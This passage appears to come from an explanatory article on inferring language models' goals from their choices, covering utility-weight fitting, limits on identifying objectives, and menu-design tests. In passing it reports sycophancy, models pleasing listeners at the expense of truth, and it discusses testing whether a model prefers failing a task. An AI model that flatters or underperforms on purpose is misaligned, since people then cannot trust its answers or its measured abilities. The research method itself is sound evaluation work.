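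*U* = *w*<sub>1</sub> × information + *w*<sub>2</sub> × kindness + *w*<sub>3</sub> × impression

The last part measures how well the words convey the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The researchers estimated this balance along with the three weights. On data not used for fitting, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters. This is a modest test because even a rough description of the models' behaviour should do better than random parameters.

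As a stronger check, Murthy and colleagues gave the models known goals. Instructions to be informative greatly increased the weight on information, as expected. Instructions to make the listener feel good mainly increased the weight on impression and shifted the projected balance towards kindness. They interpret this as a sign of sycophancy, or trying to please people at the expense of the truth. But the models had been told to make the listener feel good, so the method may instead not reliably distinguish kindness from the appearance of kindness.

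The theory also assumes in advance which three things might matter. If a model chose its words for a fourth reason, researchers fitting the theory would attribute its choices to the other three. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue more broadly in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures based on behaviour and those based on a model's internal states both assume that researchers can list and specify the possible goals.

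### What modest assumptions can achieve

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions beyond simplicity, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer objectives. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share such assumptions. An observer might assume that an AI system does not consistently pursue the opposite of its objective and that the order of the options does not affect its choices.

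Varying the environment can then remove much of the remaining ambiguity. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an experimenter who can design the environments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The result requires the agent to maximise perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, which Arghal and colleagues consider unlikely for language models. Answering a narrower question requires less, as in the database example, where one change of menu was enough to test whether the model sought access for the report.

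An observer who only wants to predict choices can also ignore some of the ambiguity. Suppose a model always chooses a over b. If the experimenter adds a growing delay to a, a maximiser that dislikes waiting will eventually switch to b, but a model with a simple habit will keep choosing a. A more complicated habit could produce the switch at the same delay. If that habit matches the maximiser's choices however the options and their results change, the two explanations lead to the same predictions, so the observer does not have to decide between them.

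The choice matters again if the planner changes, for example when developers give the model more time to reason. Murthy and colleagues estimated the balance between kindness and information that models projected, on a scale from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure information). The average was 0.23 higher for models that reasoned briefly than for models that did not reason. Some of this difference may come from other differences between the models, but it is still a good reason to repeat the estimate whenever the amount of reasoning changes.

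The most useful test is to predict choices from new menus before offering them, especially menus for which the remaining explanations predict different choices. For the task that succeeds half the time, the observer could raise the chance of success to 90% and offer the task alongside an alternative worth 1.4. The model should usually choose the task if it favours success, and the alternative if it favours failure or is indifferent. Lowering the chance of success to 10% would then distinguish a preference for failure from indifference.
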